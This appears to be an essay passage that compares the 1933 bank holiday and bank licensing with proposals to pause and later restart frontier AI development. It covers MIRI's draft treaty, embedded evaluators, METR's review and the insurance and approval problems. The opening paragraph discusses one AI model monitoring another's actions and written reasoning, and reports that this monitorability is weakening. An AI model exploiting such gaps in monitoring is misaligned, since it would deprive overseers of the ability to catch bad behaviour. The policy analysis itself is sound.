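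Developers could rely less on tests if they could catch bad behaviour as it happened. They often have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. But Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

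Bank examiners had an easier task in this respect because examining a farm mortgage did not change its value.

### Approval by those who would pay for a mistake

In 1933 the Treasury wanted each Reserve Bank to recommend the member banks it might later have to support with loans. None of the AI proposals has a close equivalent.

An AI company that restarted too early would lose money and reputation, but most of the harm from a serious accident would fall on other people. The company would bear much of the loss from waiting, because its rivals would gain customers. If the company alone decides when to restart, it therefore has a reason to do so sooner than the public would want.

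Under MIRI's draft, the American and Chinese governments would both have to approve the larger permitted training runs. Both have good reason to be careful, since both would suffer in a global catastrophe. But each could also refuse a safe project to hold the other back. The Reserve Banks had no such rivalry with the banks they reviewed.

Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. A bank supervisor's powers, by contrast, come from law. METR could still use its access to find and report problems, but it could not keep Anthropic from restarting development.

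An insurer that had to pay for any damage would be closer to a Reserve Bank, because it would risk its own money and could refuse to cover a project it thought unsafe. Insurance might work for harms such as a cyberattack on a few companies, but no insurer could pay for the catastrophes that MIRI fears.

### Repairs and provisional permission

In 1933, officials put banks that might be saved in a middle class, and conservators and the RFC later gave many of them a way to reopen. MIRI's draft has some similar features. Inspectors can require changes to a training run instead of rejecting it, and the technical body can pause a run that shows worrying behaviour until it judges the run safe to continue. The body can also approve exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

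The companies' own pauses have also been partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and tests while its largest run was on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company moved resources to safety work. A smaller developer might be unable to afford such work, and the proposals include no equivalent of the RFC to pay for it.

AISI's restart was better than the 1933 procedure in that its staff knew which three changes they had to make, while a banker who was refused a licence in March 1933 was not told what test his bank had failed. AISI also resumed most of its work after a first phase of repairs and continued with the remaining repairs. However, AISI both set the conditions and judged whether it had met them, and it was restarting tests rather than the development of more powerful models.

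Many banks reopened in 1933 based on old reports and were examined more closely later. An AI regulator could similarly allow a training run to start, test the model at several points during the run, and require a full examination before release. MIRI's draft lets the technical body ask for copies of a model during training for this purpose.

The later examination would have to be quick. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, and a developer could train a more capable model in that time.

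### Where the comparison fails

A licence could help make a weak bank sound, because deposits often returned and new capital often came in once it was licensed. Approving an AI model would not correct a dangerous goal or weak security. Public confidence in an approved model could make matters worse, because more people would use it and give it access to more important systems.

Mistakes were also easier to repair in 1933. The Treasury could revoke a licence, and the RFC could put new money into a bank that should not have opened. A government could order a company to switch off a model held only on the company's own computers, but if the company had released the model for download, the company could not get every copy back. Scher and colleagues accept that models already released cannot all be recovered, and aim only to prevent people from modifying them on a large scale.

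The number of mistakes a regulator can tolerate depends on how much harm each one does. About 2 per cent of licensed banks failed by the end of 1936, and the banking system survived. If each approval of an advanced AI project carried a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophic mistake, fifty independent approvals would carry a 64 per cent chance of at least one.

Bank examiners had also seen thousands of banks fail and knew what usually went wrong. AI researchers have a growing record of smaller incidents, and Amodei thinks they can learn a lot about alignment from current models. But nobody has been able to study a superintelligence that failed, and a method that works on today's models might not work on much more capable ones.

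Delay also caused a different kind of harm in 1933. People could not withdraw money they already had, which put great pressure on officials to reopen banks. A pause like the one MIRI proposes would leave current AI services running but delay new ones. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so in his view even a modest delay could lead to many deaths.

### Objections to restart conditions

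Some conditions might be impossible to meet. A small group of sceptical scientists could prevent a broad consensus, depending on how broad it had to be. Nobody can prove that a system will never cause serious harm. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI slowed work on Astra, saying it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities. If regulators required a developer to rule out every such danger before restarting, the weakness of current tests could prolong the pause indefinitely.

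Researchers might also need more advanced models to test whether their safety methods work on them. Amodei similarly argues that researchers would have learned little from a pause in 2023, because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that mattered. MIRI's draft partly addresses this objection by letting the technical body approve larger runs for safety evaluations. But testing a method on a dangerous model involves some of the risk that the pause is meant to prevent.

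Under MIRI's voting rule, either the United States or China could block a change to the limits, even if the science went well and most experts supported the change. Congress removed a similar obstacle to bank rescues in 1933 by letting a large majority of creditors bind the rest. A rule like that for AI would make a restart easier, but neither government is likely to join a treaty that lets other countries outvote it on a matter of national security.

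Scher and colleagues defend a long halt on the grounds that nobody knows how hard alignment will be. Governments could end the halt early if alignment proved easier than expected, but they might not be able to undo a restart that came too soon. This argument is strongest for people who think the risk of extinction is substantial, while those who think it very small have more reason to worry about the benefits a halt would delay.

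Large companies could also shape the conditions to suit themselves. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down, and argues against letting the industry regulate itself. A new company would find it much harder than Anthropic to meet a requirement to search hundreds of millions of transcripts or host a team of evaluators. If regulators let the companies with the longest safety records restart first, those companies could gain customers while others waited, as the banks licensed in March 1933 did.

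Amodei knows that critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that favour it. He has committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators before any law requires them, and he wants governments to make its competitors do the same. This would place some burden on Anthropic, but it would not protect smaller companies from rules they could not afford to follow. A regulator could reduce the problem by publishing its test, using public funds to pay for examinations, and applying lighter rules to less capable models.

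Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Scher and colleagues agree that a pause by the United States alone would achieve little. In 2025 they estimated that it would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They therefore want a global agreement, though they acknowledge governments are not yet willing to sign one. Even with an agreement in force, a government that suspected another of running a secret project might abandon the halt and build superintelligence itself, whether or not anyone had met the conditions for a restart.
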